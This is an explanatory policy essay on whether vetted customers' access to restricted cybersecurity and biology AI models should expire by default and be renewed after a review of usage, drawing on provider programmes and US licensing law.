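# Time-limited access to powerful AI models, renewed after a review of how it was used

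## What an access grant is and how it can end

An access grant is permission for a named person or organisation to use a restricted AI model, or a model with reduced safeguards, for stated purposes. AI companies give these grants to customers they have vetted. The clearest examples are in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers use the same skills. A grant can run until the company withdraws it, or it can end on a set date unless someone reviews how the customer has used the model and decides to renew it.

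### Hosted models and their safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, host their most capable models, which means they run the models on computers they control and send customers the answers but never a copy of the model. The company that runs the model is the provider. A person usually reaches a hosted model through an account in an app or on a website. A customer's software reaches it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Each request carries a credential that identifies the account. The simplest credential described in Anthropic's *Authentication* is an API key, a secret string that the customer generates and sends with every request.

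When a provider hosts a model, every prompt and answer passes through its machines, so it can screen the traffic, record it or stop serving the account. A company that publishes a model's files for download can do none of this with the downloaded copies, so time-limited access makes sense only for hosted models.

Classifiers, separate AI systems that run alongside the model, do much of the screening by blocking requests that look dangerous. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trains them to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power system, help attackers far more than defenders, and the classifiers should block them all. High-risk dual use covers work that security professionals do routinely but criminals also do, such as breaking into a network or writing code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic also blocks this by default.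 The classifiers allow some low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. They should allow all benign work, such as debugging, but Anthropic adds what it calls a safety margin to the boundary and accepts that this will block some harmless requests.

Members of the public experience these controls as a pause or a missing answer. OpenAI explains in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that it runs an extra automated check on some requests about these subjects and may withhold content it cannot provide safely.

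High-risk dual-use requests are difficult to screen. According to Anthropic, legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier that works on the text of a request has little evidence of either, since a criminal and a hired tester may type the same words. The default block therefore applies to both. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

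OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for its programme for cyber defenders, is based on the reasoning that a provider can block less when it knows who the customer is. OpenAI asks applicants for identification and details of their professional work, but concedes that this will not prevent all misuse. Under Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, approval lifts only the blocks on dual-use work, and prohibited uses stay blocked.

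### The parts of a grant

Suppose clients pay a 40-person penetration-testing firm to attack their systems and report how it got in. Part of the job is exploit development, which means writing code that uses a software flaw to break in, so that the client can see the flaw matters. The public version of a leading model will mostly refuse to help with this, so the firm applies to the provider and obtains a one-year grant to use a model for exploit development.

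The firm is invented, but its application would be ordinary. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* places exploit development in a tier called Red Team Access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can apply if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted report, statement of work or client reference from the past 12 months. The word "grant" is Anthropic's own. *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that Anthropic issues a grant to an organisation, whose administrator then attaches it to a workspace, a walled-off part of the account. The one-year term is also hypothetical, as Anthropic states no end date for these grants and OpenAI states none for its approvals.

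A grant has five parts: a holder, a scope, a term, a set of conditions, and a rule for what happens at the end.

The holder is the person or organisation the provider has given permission to. Here the holder is the firm, not the individual testers, who may change. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists factors the company weighs in deciding who may hold a grant, including the nature of the applicant's work, whether Anthropic can verify the applicant's identity, the legal environment the applicant operates in, and whom the work ultimately serves.

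Scope means the users, purposes, models and accounts that the grant covers. Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 users, so a testing firm of 40 fits, but the firm may add only people from the team it named in its application. Anthropic's basic approval covers security work on the holder's own systems. Because the firm tests other people's systems, it needs a second approval, as a managed service, under which its staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* also sets a narrow scope. Approval for Daybreak Blue, the lower of the programme's two tiers, applies only to the authorised person or service, the workspace or project, the model and the product.

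Of the four elements of scope, the models are the easiest to overlook. Anthropic's October text extended its tiers to "new models moving forward". A grant worded like that becomes more powerful with each release, without anyone deciding again whether the holder should have it. OpenAI instead requires separate approval for its GPT-6 Cyber model, even for customers who already have Daybreak Red, the higher tier.

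The term is how long the grant is valid, which is one year in the firm's case. The conditions are what the holder must do throughout that time. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for background checks, organisation-controlled devices, controls on outbound network traffic and login methods that resist phishing. By default, it also requires the customer to let it retain data. A condition can have its own deadline, which is easy to mistake for the end of the term. For instance, Anthropic's lowest tier no longer permits long-lived API keys from 15 December 2026, but a customer who switches to another kind of credential by then keeps its grant.

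The end rule determines what happens if the last day of the term arrives and nobody has done anything. Under expiry by default, access stops. Under automatic renewal, which is common in commercial contracts, access continues unless somebody objects. A grant that renews automatically has a stated term but behaves much like one with no end date, so the term and the end rule need separate names.

### Expiry and its look-alikes

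Expiry is the end of a grant on the date the provider set when issuing it. It implies no finding against the holder. The testing firm knew the end date from the first day.

Revocation is a provider's decision to end a holder's access before the grant expires. Anthropic reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw" access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's terms for participants, which appear in English in the Albanian edition of its application form, *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, allow it to terminate access without refund at its sole discretion. Revocation happens only if someone at the provider notices a problem and decides that it is serious enough, whereas a grant that expires by default ends unless someone acts to continue it.

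A provider may revoke access even when the user has done nothing wrong. OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue access from the affected individual accounts after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited those users to verify again under its current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. Much like people whose grants had expired, they needed a new approval, but without a fixed end date they could not know in advance when they would lose access.

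A suspension pauses access without ending the permission, and access returns when the reason for the pause has gone. When activity on one of its cyber models passes certain thresholds of suspicion, OpenAI may limit access while it reviews the traffic, and customers who want access back before the seven-day period ends can contact support. OpenAI describes such access as "temporarily revoked", which blurs the useful distinction between suspension and revocation. If the customer labels each end user's requests with a separate identifier, OpenAI can cut off one person. Otherwise it may cut off the whole organisation, so one employee's suspicious-looking activity could halt everyone's work at the testing firm. A suspension can also happen for reasons other than suspicion. If a Red Team customer using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its cap of 75 users, every workspace loses access until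 the number comes back down.

The expiry of a credential causes the most confusion, because something does expire. A customer who creates an API key in Anthropic's console can set it to last three hours, a day, seven days, thirty days, some other period, or indefinitely. Requests made with an expired key return an error. The customer then creates a new key and carries on, and nobody at the provider asks how the old one was used.

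An expiring credential protects against theft, since a thief who copies the key can use it only until it expires, while an expiring permission limits the rightful holder. The two can last for very different lengths of time. Organisations applying for Red Team Access must attest that they replace their API keys at least every seven days, so a customer could go through 52 keys in a year under one unbroken permission. Anthropic sets a stricter rule in its developer console, where customers in that tier must turn API keys off. In *Workload Identity Federation*, Anthropic recommends using tokens that expire within minutes and that the customer's software renews automatically. Access that looks very short-lived in a security audit may therefore rest on a permission with no end date.

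Finally, access can end because the provider retires the model. Providers regularly retire old models, and according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail for all customers. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for models it has released publicly. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model open only to customers with existing approval, on 1 February 2027, and advised them to move to the most capable cyber model available to them. The retirement involves no judgement about any of these customers. Its effect on a grant depends on the grant's scope. If the testing firm's grant names a single model, the firm loses access when that model is retired, even if the term has not ended. If the grant also covers successors, the firm moves to a newer and probably stronger model for the rest of the term.

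### What a reviewer can ask

A renewal review is the examination, at or before the end of a term, that determines whether the provider renews the grant, narrows it or lets it end. A reviewer might ask any of three different questions, and OpenAI's participant terms contain a duty that corresponds to each.

A renewal review can check whether the holder has changed since it was approved. Over a year, a testing firm might get a new owner or lose the certified testers whose credentials helped it win approval. OpenAI's customers must report material changes to the information in their application. A reviewer can also check for changes in company registers and certification directories, much as when the firm first applied.

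Another question is whether the holder still needs the access. OpenAI's customers may give access only to personnel with a valid need. If the firm has stopped developing exploits and now sells compliance audits, the grant still carries risk but no longer brings any benefit. A recent contract or client reference would settle the question. A count of the firm's requests would also help, and the reviewer would not have to read them.

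A reviewer must also check whether the holder used the access as agreed. OpenAI, for example, limits use to legitimate, defensive and authorised security work. A tester at a genuine firm with plenty of work may still have built an exploit against a company that never hired the firm, and no register or client reference will reveal that. Only this question needs usage records: the stored prompts, outputs, tool calls (the actions a model takes in other software), account data and safety flags that show how the customer used the grant. If the provider keeps no such records, as Anthropic permits for some customers with an exemption from data retention, a reviewer can check identity and need but must trust that the customer used the access as agreed. Even full records may not be enough, because they can show which system an exploit was meant for, but the proof that the system's owner agreed to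 the test may be in a contract the provider has never seen.

Expiry and the review of records can therefore be used separately. A provider could let every grant lapse after a year and renew it on proof of identity and need alone. Or it could read usage records continuously under a grant that never expires, and revoke the grant if it finds a problem. The proposal for time-limited access combines the two, so evaluating it means asking both whether the firm's grant should end by default after a year and whether a review of its records can justify renewing it.

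## How AI companies and the US government grant access today

For cybersecurity, OpenAI and Anthropic already do most of what such a scheme would require. Both companies check applicants before approving them, monitor them afterwards and can withdraw their access. The only missing part is an end date, which Anthropic does set in its programme for life scientists. Several academic awards also last a year, but when they end, recipients usually lose a subsidy rather than access.

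### Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access until 6 October 2026, when the company split it into three. Both companies describe tiers that differ in who may apply and for what work.

| Tier | Who may apply | Intended work | Cap on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Reviewing and patching code, analysing malware, responding to incidents | None stated |
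| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, controlled vulnerability research | None stated |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Security operations, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | No default cap |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | 75 |
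| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | 25 |

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, hold a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect the account with a physical security key, a small device used for signing in. Organisations answer questions about their security work and name the workspace they expect to use. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

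Daybreak customers may test other people's systems only with explicit authorisation. The 40-person testing firm could use Daybreak Red on a client's network if the client had agreed to the test, but it could not pass the access on to the client. To use GPT-6 Cyber, the firm would also need separate approval and would have to connect from approved network addresses.

A Daybreak Blue approval can lose much of its value without ending. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but on several newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue customers get the same safeguards as the public. OpenAI is working to extend the tier to Astra. If it stopped extending the tier to newer models, the approval would cover nothing once OpenAI had retired the last model it applied to. The customer would then lose the tier's privileges on a date that depended on OpenAI's release schedule, not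 on the customer's conduct.

Organisations that join Daybreak, formally named Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), accept a contract called the Participant Addendum, which is part of OpenAI's application form. Customers must report changes in their application details "during the term in which TAC is used", which has no stated length and continues for as long as they use the programme. Failing to report a change is a material breach, a violation serious enough that the other side can usually end the contract.

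OpenAI may also demand further documents or assurances before it permits continued access. It could use this clause to hold a renewal review of any customer at any time and cut off those who answer poorly. But the clause does not require OpenAI to review anyone, so a customer who never attracts its attention keeps its access.

Anthropic asks for more evidence in the higher tiers. Applicants for Defense Access pass an identity check, describe their work and accept the terms, and organisations also confirm basic account security. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm must attest to stricter security controls but needs only one item of professional evidence, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A company's in-house team must document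 the company's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also supply certifications, published work or a redacted test report. Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test systems such as power grids and list the activities they cannot carry out under Red Team Access.

Much of this evidence goes out of date. Anthropic wants security certificates to be current and CVE credits to be recent, and it limits the age of a small firm's references. It evidently regards older proof as weak when it first decides whether to grant access, but it sets no date for seeing fresh proof once it has approved a team. A testing firm could keep Red Team Access for months after its accreditation lapsed, unless someone at Anthropic noticed.

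One successful applicant has posted online Anthropic's approval message, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), dated 2 September. The approval covers one account organisation and the uses described in the application. Anthropic says monitoring will be ongoing and reserves the right to revoke or narrow the approval if the customer's activity falls outside those uses. The message gives no expiry date and doesn't mention renewal, and Anthropic added neither when it introduced the three tiers a month later.

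OpenAI's right to withdraw access is broader than Anthropic's, since OpenAI may withdraw it whenever it considers that necessary for the safety of its services or its business. Suppose the testing firm gives up exploit development and nobody there uses the model for eight months. OpenAI's clause is broad enough to let it close the grant. Anthropic's stated grounds all concern things a customer has done, so they do not clearly cover a firm that has stopped using the model. If they don't, the grant would stay open, and a thief who took over one of the firm's accounts could still use the model.

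### Security deadlines

Both companies have set deadlines for existing users to meet new security conditions. OpenAI gave individual Blue users until 1 October 2026 to meet its account requirements, including the physical key. The 15 December deadline for Anthropic's Defense Access customers covers phishing-resistant login methods as well as API keys.

Neither company has to read any prompts to enforce its deadline. On 1 October 2026, a Blue user who has only ever patched open-source software will lose access if they have not bought a security key. A user who has broken into strangers' servers with the model will keep access if they own a key, unless OpenAI's monitoring catches them. The key requirement does not test how people use the model, though it is sensible because it makes accounts harder to steal.

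Missing the deadline has a similar effect to expiry. OpenAI tells users who lose approval over their security settings to correct them, verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success. The requirement continues after the deadline, so a user who later removes the last qualifying key can also lose approval. But a user who keeps the account in order never faces another decision, whereas under expiry by default, even users with perfect security settings would face one at the end of each term.

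### Biology programmes

OpenAI handles biology much as it handles cybersecurity. Vetted organisations can apply through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* to use its mainline models for legitimate life-science work. Those that need its most capable biology models apply separately for GPT-Rosalind. Customers must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. They must also be willing to supply more documents "throughout the access period", but OpenAI does not state the length of that period. OpenAI can end access at its sole discretion.

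The biology form also asks applicants to attest to controls against misuse by their own staff, and OpenAI lists "periodic access reviews" as one example. OpenAI therefore expects laboratories to check regularly who still has access, but it does not commit to reviewing its own list of laboratories.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another route, open to selected institutions that already have service agreements. OpenAI considers each applicant's biosafety and security controls and intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block help with weapons. OpenAI does not say how long this access lasts either.

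Anthropic sets a time limit on access through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers specialised access to eligible life-science organisations. The standard term is 365 days and the term for high-risk access is about 182 days, according to *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026), which examined ten programmes that give academic and nonprofit researchers access to AI models or computing. The figures come from public documents captured on 19 September 2026. Two separate AI-assisted readings of those documents agreed on the duration of all ten programmes, so the durations are among the study's firmer results.

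A provider can evidently set an end date on vetted customers' access and shorten the term where the risk is higher. But Lavinda recorded only how long a term lasts, not what a laboratory must do to renew it. Anthropic might review the laboratory's usage records, repeat the identity check or simply renew, and only the usage review would match the proposal for time-limited access.

Anthropic, oddly, gives a standard laboratory access for a year but sets no end date for a team of professional exploit writers. Perhaps it fears a single misuse of biology more than a single break-in. If so, the same reasoning would support a fixed term for Specialized Access, since its holders may test flight systems and power grids.

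### The US government's role

Before October, Project Glasswing let a group of organisations that secure the most critical software use Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In June 2026 the government became directly involved in deciding who could use these models. After an export directive that month, a group of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 once the government approved it on 26 June, according to Turner, a reporter for the technology news site DIGIT. Talks continued on extending access to more Glasswing partners.

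The government now also takes part in decisions about individual applicants. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application "in depth in collaboration with the US government", so it gives no target time for a decision. It does not state what officials look at, whether they can veto an applicant, or whether their agreement expires. A testing team could therefore know which documents to send Anthropic without knowing what would satisfy the government.

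The government's broader policy is harder to examine. It includes Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (an executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies), a framework from August, and lists of "trusted partners". The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot consult it to learn how an organisation joins a list, how long it stays there or why it might be removed. They therefore cannot tell whether a place on a list is more like a one-year grant or an open-ended one, and an organisation that does not know the criteria cannot prepare for a renewal review. If providers rely on the lists when they grant access, a customer removed from a list could lose access even if the provider has no complaint.

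The addendum also contains extra terms for government bodies and their contractors, who can be customers under OpenAI's Government Trusted Access for Cyber. Contractors may use this access only to support an approved government purpose, which excludes general corporate security work. When a contractor's government work finishes, it has no permitted use left, although its approval is still open. A narrow purpose can therefore end a grant in practice, provided the contractor reports that the work is over and somebody closes the account.

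### Academic awards

Some academic awards end on a fixed date, but often only the subsidy ends. In August 2026 Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 seats on its Claude subscriptions for one year. Standard seats were free, and premium seats, with five times the usage limit, cost $15 a month. After its 12 months, a laboratory loses the discount but can keep the subscription at the then-current price. Anthropic (2026) also offered rare-disease researchers up to $50,000 in credits over six months. Such subsidies can end without anyone reviewing a laboratory's prompts.

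Six of Lavinda's ten programmes have no stated duration. They include computing allocations from the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Pilot (a US public research programme) and Stanford's grants of Google Cloud credits.

Lavinda mainly studies the delay between winning an award and having permission to use it, which the study calls the authorization gap. Across the ten programmes, both readings found just three hidden requirements that only a university could meet, though Lavinda had expected many. Lavinda met a different obstacle at one US university, which told staff to contact its IT department before acquiring even free AI products. After winning a 25-seat workspace there, Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use it with public or otherwise unrestricted research information. The system created a ticket, but 18 days later nobody had given a substantive reply.

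This is a single case reported by a participant, so it shows that such a delay can happen but not how often. The study does not measure how many awards go unused, and providers' public reports would not settle the question either, since seven of the ten programmes report no measure of use or outcomes.

Even so, the case matters for the design of a fixed term. Under Anthropic's plan for scientists, the discounted year can start on the day a laboratory signs up, even if its university has not approved the work. A delay of 18 days uses up about 5% of a one-year term and 10% of a 182-day one. Delays also make usage records harder to interpret, because a laboratory with few logged requests may not need the model, or may have spent months waiting for its own administrators. A reviewer who assumed that low use meant lack of need would penalise researchers for having a slow university. Lavinda suggests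 that programmes track the time to first use, whether the institution has cleared the work, and whether the project is still active after a fixed interval such as 90 days. A reviewer could use this information to tell whether a laboratory did not want access or was delayed in using it.

### A proposal for regulated tiers

In the commercial programmes, the provider writes most of the rules and enforces them itself. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that national AI safety institutes and an international standards body set the rules for access instead. It sorts AI systems into three tiers according to capability, autonomy, the possible consequences in the field where they are used, and a combined measure of purpose and demonstrated safety. A system goes into the highest tier that any of these indicates. Anyone could use a small teaching model, even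 anonymously, but only vetted organisations could use the most powerful systems, through hosted services or other controlled arrangements, with identity checks and full records of use.

For this top tier, Toh and Jain list what an operator can still do after release: monitor, throttle, revoke, patch and retire. None of these happens on a set date unless someone schedules it. An official overseeing thousands of grants could overlook a dormant one as easily as an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic could, and it would stay open until someone thought to close it.

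## The case for expiry by default, and the case against

The appeal of an end date is that it closes a forgotten grant, but the same forgetfulness would also cut off a holder who was using the access well. The full argument for expiry by default needs five premises:

1. Holders, their staff, the models and the threats change after a provider approves a grant.
2. Providers revoke grants too rarely, because someone has to notice a problem, gather evidence and act against a customer.
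3. Expiry moves the burden of acting and the burden of proof to the holder, and it is fair to put them there.
4. A renewal review can tell good use from bad.
5. The harm that expiry prevents is greater than the cost it imposes.

If all five are true, providers should let each grant end on a set date unless a review of the holder's use supports renewing it.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are empirical. Premise 3 combines a fact about how expiry works with a principle about who should bear the burden. Premise 5 is also mixed, because a firm can count the days of work it loses, but deciding how many lost days are worth one prevented break-in requires a value judgment.

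The proposal could still work if premise 4 is false, because a provider can run renewals without reading usage records. It would be much weaker without premise 2, because an end date adds little if providers already revoke access promptly.

Proposals for governing access to frontier models tend to cover who gets access and who decides, but not how access ends. Four Comcast employees, writing for the Aspen Institute's Aspen Digital programme (2026), call for public eligibility rules, misuse thresholds and predefined consequences. Like Toh and Jain, they propose no end date.

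### Dates and triggers

Few people would deny that the holders of access change, but they disagree about whether an expiry date is the right response. A provider could instead require a new approval whenever something important changes. If someone buys the 40-person testing firm in the second month of its grant, a duty to report the sale can alert the provider at once. A one-year term alone would let the new owner keep access for another ten months.

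The US Department of Agriculture, which licenses zoos, animal dealers and breeders, uses both methods. Licensees could once acquire many more animals, or very different ones, without showing that they could care for them. The department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) observed that licensees sometimes struggled to comply after such changes. APHIS's *Animal Welfare; Amendments to Licensing Provisions and to Requirements for Dogs* (2020) requires a business to get a new licence every three years, and sooner if it changes its owner, site or type of activity, or wants to keep more animals than its licence allows.

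The best case for an expiry date is that it prompts a review even when nobody reports a change in who has access or what they use it for. A trigger, such as a change of ownership, usually depends on the holder to report it honestly. A new owner with bad intentions has good reason to hide the sale, and a tester who has started selling exploits to criminals will not tell the firm. A date is less useful for changes in the models, because the provider knows when it releases a new one and can limit the grant to older models.

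One commenter on the animal rule asked why a licensee with an excellent record should have to reapply when a simple renewal would do. APHIS answered that the process would be simple for anyone who complied, with less paperwork and lower fees. That makes the review easier but does not explain why a good licensee needs one. A better answer is that a clean record is evidence about the people who produced it, and they may have left. The commenter has a point if the testing firm still has the same owner, staff and line of work, and a check of public registers may be enough to establish most of that.

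### Unused powers of revocation

An end date can be useful even though providers can already withdraw access at any time, because they may not use that power. An employee who closes a paying customer's account can expect a complaint and may have to defend the decision to colleagues in sales, but will usually hear nothing more about a doubtful account that is left open.

Animal licensing provides evidence of this reluctance. *Administrative License Renewal and Due Process* (Winders, 2018) describes an inspection of Cricket Hollow Zoo in Iowa on 27 May 2015. Inspectors found violations of eleven welfare standards affecting at least 77 animals. Five of the violations had also been found at the previous inspection. The department renewed the zoo's licence the same day.

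Winders calls the zoo an extreme example, but internal audits found others. One found that the department had renewed 49 licences while it knew the facilities were in violation. Another found 28 renewals for facilities whose violations potentially endangered their animals. Winders worked for the foundation of PETA, an animal-rights group that had sued the department over its renewals, but the figures come from the department's own inspector general.

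These cases only partly support the premise. Officials had recorded the violations and still did not act, which suggests that acting is the hard step. But the licences also had yearly end dates, and these did not help.

The department defended its practice by saying that fair legal procedure prevented it from refusing renewals and that it lacked the resources to check compliance each time. A private provider could not easily use the legal excuse, but it might well be short of reviewers. Unlike a zoo inspector, it can screen traffic automatically and suspend an account within hours. This monitoring should catch much flagrant misuse. Expiry would add most where monitoring is less likely to detect a problem, such as when a firm has stopped trading or its certified testers have all left, since neither event produces a suspicious prompt.

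A provider could estimate how many open-ended grants it should have revoked by checking how many in a random sample it would approve again today. Nobody can count them directly, since the provider would not have noticed many of them. If nearly all of the sample passed, the case for expiry would be much weaker.

### The burdens of acting and of proof

Under an open-ended grant, the provider must act to end access. Expiry by default shifts the burden of acting to the holder, who must seek renewal to keep access. The burden of proof falls on the party that loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and expiry shifts it to the holder only if the reviewer demands fresh proof.

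The Department of Agriculture used to make licensees apply for renewal every year but prove almost nothing. First-time applicants had to demonstrate that they met the welfare standards, but a licensee seeking renewal sent in a one-page form and an annual fee. According to Winders, the department then renewed the licence regardless of violations, a process it described as "rubberstamping". A provider that copied this arrangement would in practice be granting permanent access, despite the yearly paperwork.

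APHIS abolished licence renewal in 2020. When a three-year licence ends, the licensee must now apply for a new one and show compliance at an inspection. An equivalent rule would require the testing firm to provide current certificates and evidence of authorised work, rather than a signed statement that nothing had changed. Without such proof, the review would be routine from the start, though even a demanding review can become routine, as often happens with sunset clauses.

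One principled reason to put the burden of proof on the holder is that the holder has the evidence. The testing firm, for instance, keeps its clients' written permissions. Another reason is that if the firm misuses the model, much of the harm falls on strangers who had no say in granting it access.

No firm can prove that it went a year without misusing a model, so a fair review would have to require evidence that an honest firm can supply. The reviewer might pick five tests from the usage records and ask the firm for the client's written permission for each. If the firm produced all five, the provider would need a specific reason to refuse renewal.

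When a government is holding back a whole model, some favor the opposite default, in which the restriction expires rather than the permission. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that official review of a new model should have a maximum length, after which the company may release it. To keep the restriction, the government would have to invoke a legal authority and state its basis.

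Both positions can be right if whoever wants an exception to the ordinary rule must justify it. A government that blocks a release wants an exception to a company's freedom to publish its product, and a firm that asks for reduced safeguards wants an exception to the limits on everybody else. But the provider wrote those limits, and Anthropic accepts that its safeguards block some harmless work. A penetration tester doing lawful work might therefore argue that the provider should justify the block, and data about misuse won't fully settle that disagreement.

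### Reading confidential work

A review of use requires a person or system to examine what the holder did. For a security-testing firm, those records show how to break into its clients' systems, and a reviewer might see flaws that a hospital or bank has not yet fixed. The clients agreed to let the firm test their systems, but they may not have agreed to let an AI company study the results.

Providers already collect much of this material. A renewal review would still add to the intrusion, since the provider might have to keep records longer and show them to more people.

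A provider could limit how much of a user's work it sees by starting the review with request counts and safety flags, and opening transcripts only if those gave it reason to. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store data in cloud infrastructure they control. That would help with concerns about who holds the data, but a reviewer who needs to know what a tester did must still see some of the work.

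Reading users' transcripts is an intrusion that is easier to defend if reviewers can tell misuse from honest testing. They may miss real misuse or accuse an honest tester. A provider that finds its reviewers can't tell the two apart should stop reading transcripts at renewal and check only identity and need.

### Paperwork and leverage

A renewal review requires a fixed amount of work, which is a greater burden for small holders. Suppose the application takes 40 hours to prepare. That is an hour per employee at the 40-person testing firm, but 36 seconds per employee at a company with 4,000 staff. The smaller firm may also face heavier requirements, as it already would for Anthropic's Red Team Access if it lacked a recognised accreditation or similar proof.

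A provider could do some of the renewal work itself. Anthropic tells applicants that links to public registries and certification directories speed up a review, and it could check the same pages again a year later. The firm would still have to spend time on client references and test reports.

If small firms gave up, their larger competitors would gain. The Comcast employees warn in their paper for Aspen Digital that selective access based on unclear criteria can distort competition within a sector. Comcast is a possible customer for such access and would benefit from clearer rules, but the warning applies more strongly to a firm of 40 people.

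Renewal also gives the provider leverage. Suppose the firm's founder has written an article criticising the provider's safety record, and the firm's access expires in two months. The founder knows the provider will decide whether to renew it, and may choose not to publish the article even if the provider makes no threat. The firm might accept a price rise for the same reason.

Governments can apply pressure too. RUSI, a British defence think tank, is especially concerned that they can shape what AI companies offer when each company negotiates its terms alone. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* also asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and with what recourse for those turned away.

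Officials have already influenced who gets a model. According to the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration later approved a broad launch. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects identity checks to become more burdensome and access more geopolitically motivated, partly because rivals train their own models on the outputs of leading ones. Renewal dates would be a convenient time to apply stricter rules to existing customers, although the June 2026 shutdown showed that a government doesn't have to wait for one.

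A defender of expiry can reply that providers have this leverage even when access doesn't expire. The terms in OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Malay edition of its application form, allow the company at any time to make continued access conditional on the customer accepting additional requirements.

That reply is only partly successful. A provider can retaliate against a critic without an end date, but an end date makes retaliation easier to hide and therefore easier to carry out. If the provider revokes the critic's access in the middle of a term, the critic can point to the decision and ask what prompted it. If the term ends, a reviewer can call the evidence insufficient or leave the application unread.

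The usual remedies are published criteria, written reasons for a refusal, and an appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. The current programmes offer less. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants reapply after seven days, which helps a firm that forgot to include a certificate but not one that thinks the reviewer was biased. OpenAI's addendum contains no appeal procedure.

A provider could settle some appeals on written documents alone, without anything like a trial. Winders cites an estimate that perhaps 90 per cent of US agency decisions in individual cases do not require a formal hearing, and agencies can settle some of these on documents alone. Moving the decision to a public regulator, as Toh and Jain recommend, would reduce the commercial motive for abuse but leave the political one. They also concede that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer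 hands, and a strict renewal process would concentrate it further.

Given these costs, expiry is most likely to do more good than harm where a single misuse could be disastrous and there are few holders to review. Anthropic's Specialized Access, for teams that test power grids and flight systems, fits that description. Daybreak Blue is a weaker candidate because it admits individuals who mostly review and patch code. Reading each person's records every year would be expensive and intrusive, and would reduce risk by less.

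### How US law handles delay

Even a fair reviewer can be slow, and a holder may then lose access without having done anything wrong. Congress addressed this problem for federal licences in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how US agencies make decisions. Under what is now 5 U.S.C. 558(c), if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity, such as running a business, submits a timely and sufficient renewal application, the licence does not expire until the agency has made a final decision.

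*Section 9--Sanctions and Powers*, a chapter of the US Attorney General's 1947 manual on the Act, explains the reasoning. A licensee that applies properly and on time has done all it can, so it should not suffer because the agency failed to get to its application. Agencies may set reasonable deadlines for applications.

The same subsection usually requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice of the facts and a chance to demonstrate or achieve compliance before it begins proceedings to suspend or revoke the licence. The agency can skip this step if the holder acted wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action. The Attorney General's manual gives the example of authorities suspending a pilot's licence while they investigate an accident.

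Holders do not get this second chance when a licence expires. Winders explains that courts distinguish between a licence that an agency revokes and one that expires on its own terms. An agency therefore owes the holder less warning when it refuses to renew a licence than when it revokes one. People who worry about leverage have reason to dislike this difference, because it gives agencies a reason to wait until the end of the term.

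These rules apply to agencies, which the *Administrative Procedure Act* (reproduced by the National Archives) defines as authorities of the US Government, so they don't bind OpenAI or Anthropic. A private provider grants access under its own terms. If it lets that access lapse while a renewal application is waiting for review, the customer must rely on the contract. A provider could write the federal rule into the contract, but the rule would sometimes protect a customer who should lose access.

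### Two renewals at the testing firm

Suppose the testing firm's one-year grant ends on 30 June, and the provider has no rule that extends it during a review. The firm applies for renewal on 2 June, four weeks ahead. Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications in two weeks, but warns that high demand is making these reviews take longer. If the review takes seven weeks, the firm loses access on 30 June and gets it back on 21 July, after the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

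If all 40 employees rely on the model, the gap disrupts 120 person-weeks of work. The firm may miss a deadline, and a client may wait longer to learn about a dangerous flaw. A rule like the one for federal licences would prevent this by keeping the grant in force until 21 July.

Suppose the dates are the same and that rule is in place, but one tester has spent the spring building exploits against a company that never hired the firm. The managers don't know, so they submit a complete application on time, and the tester keeps access for three more weeks. If the managers did know, they could gain still more time by answering the reviewer's questions slowly.

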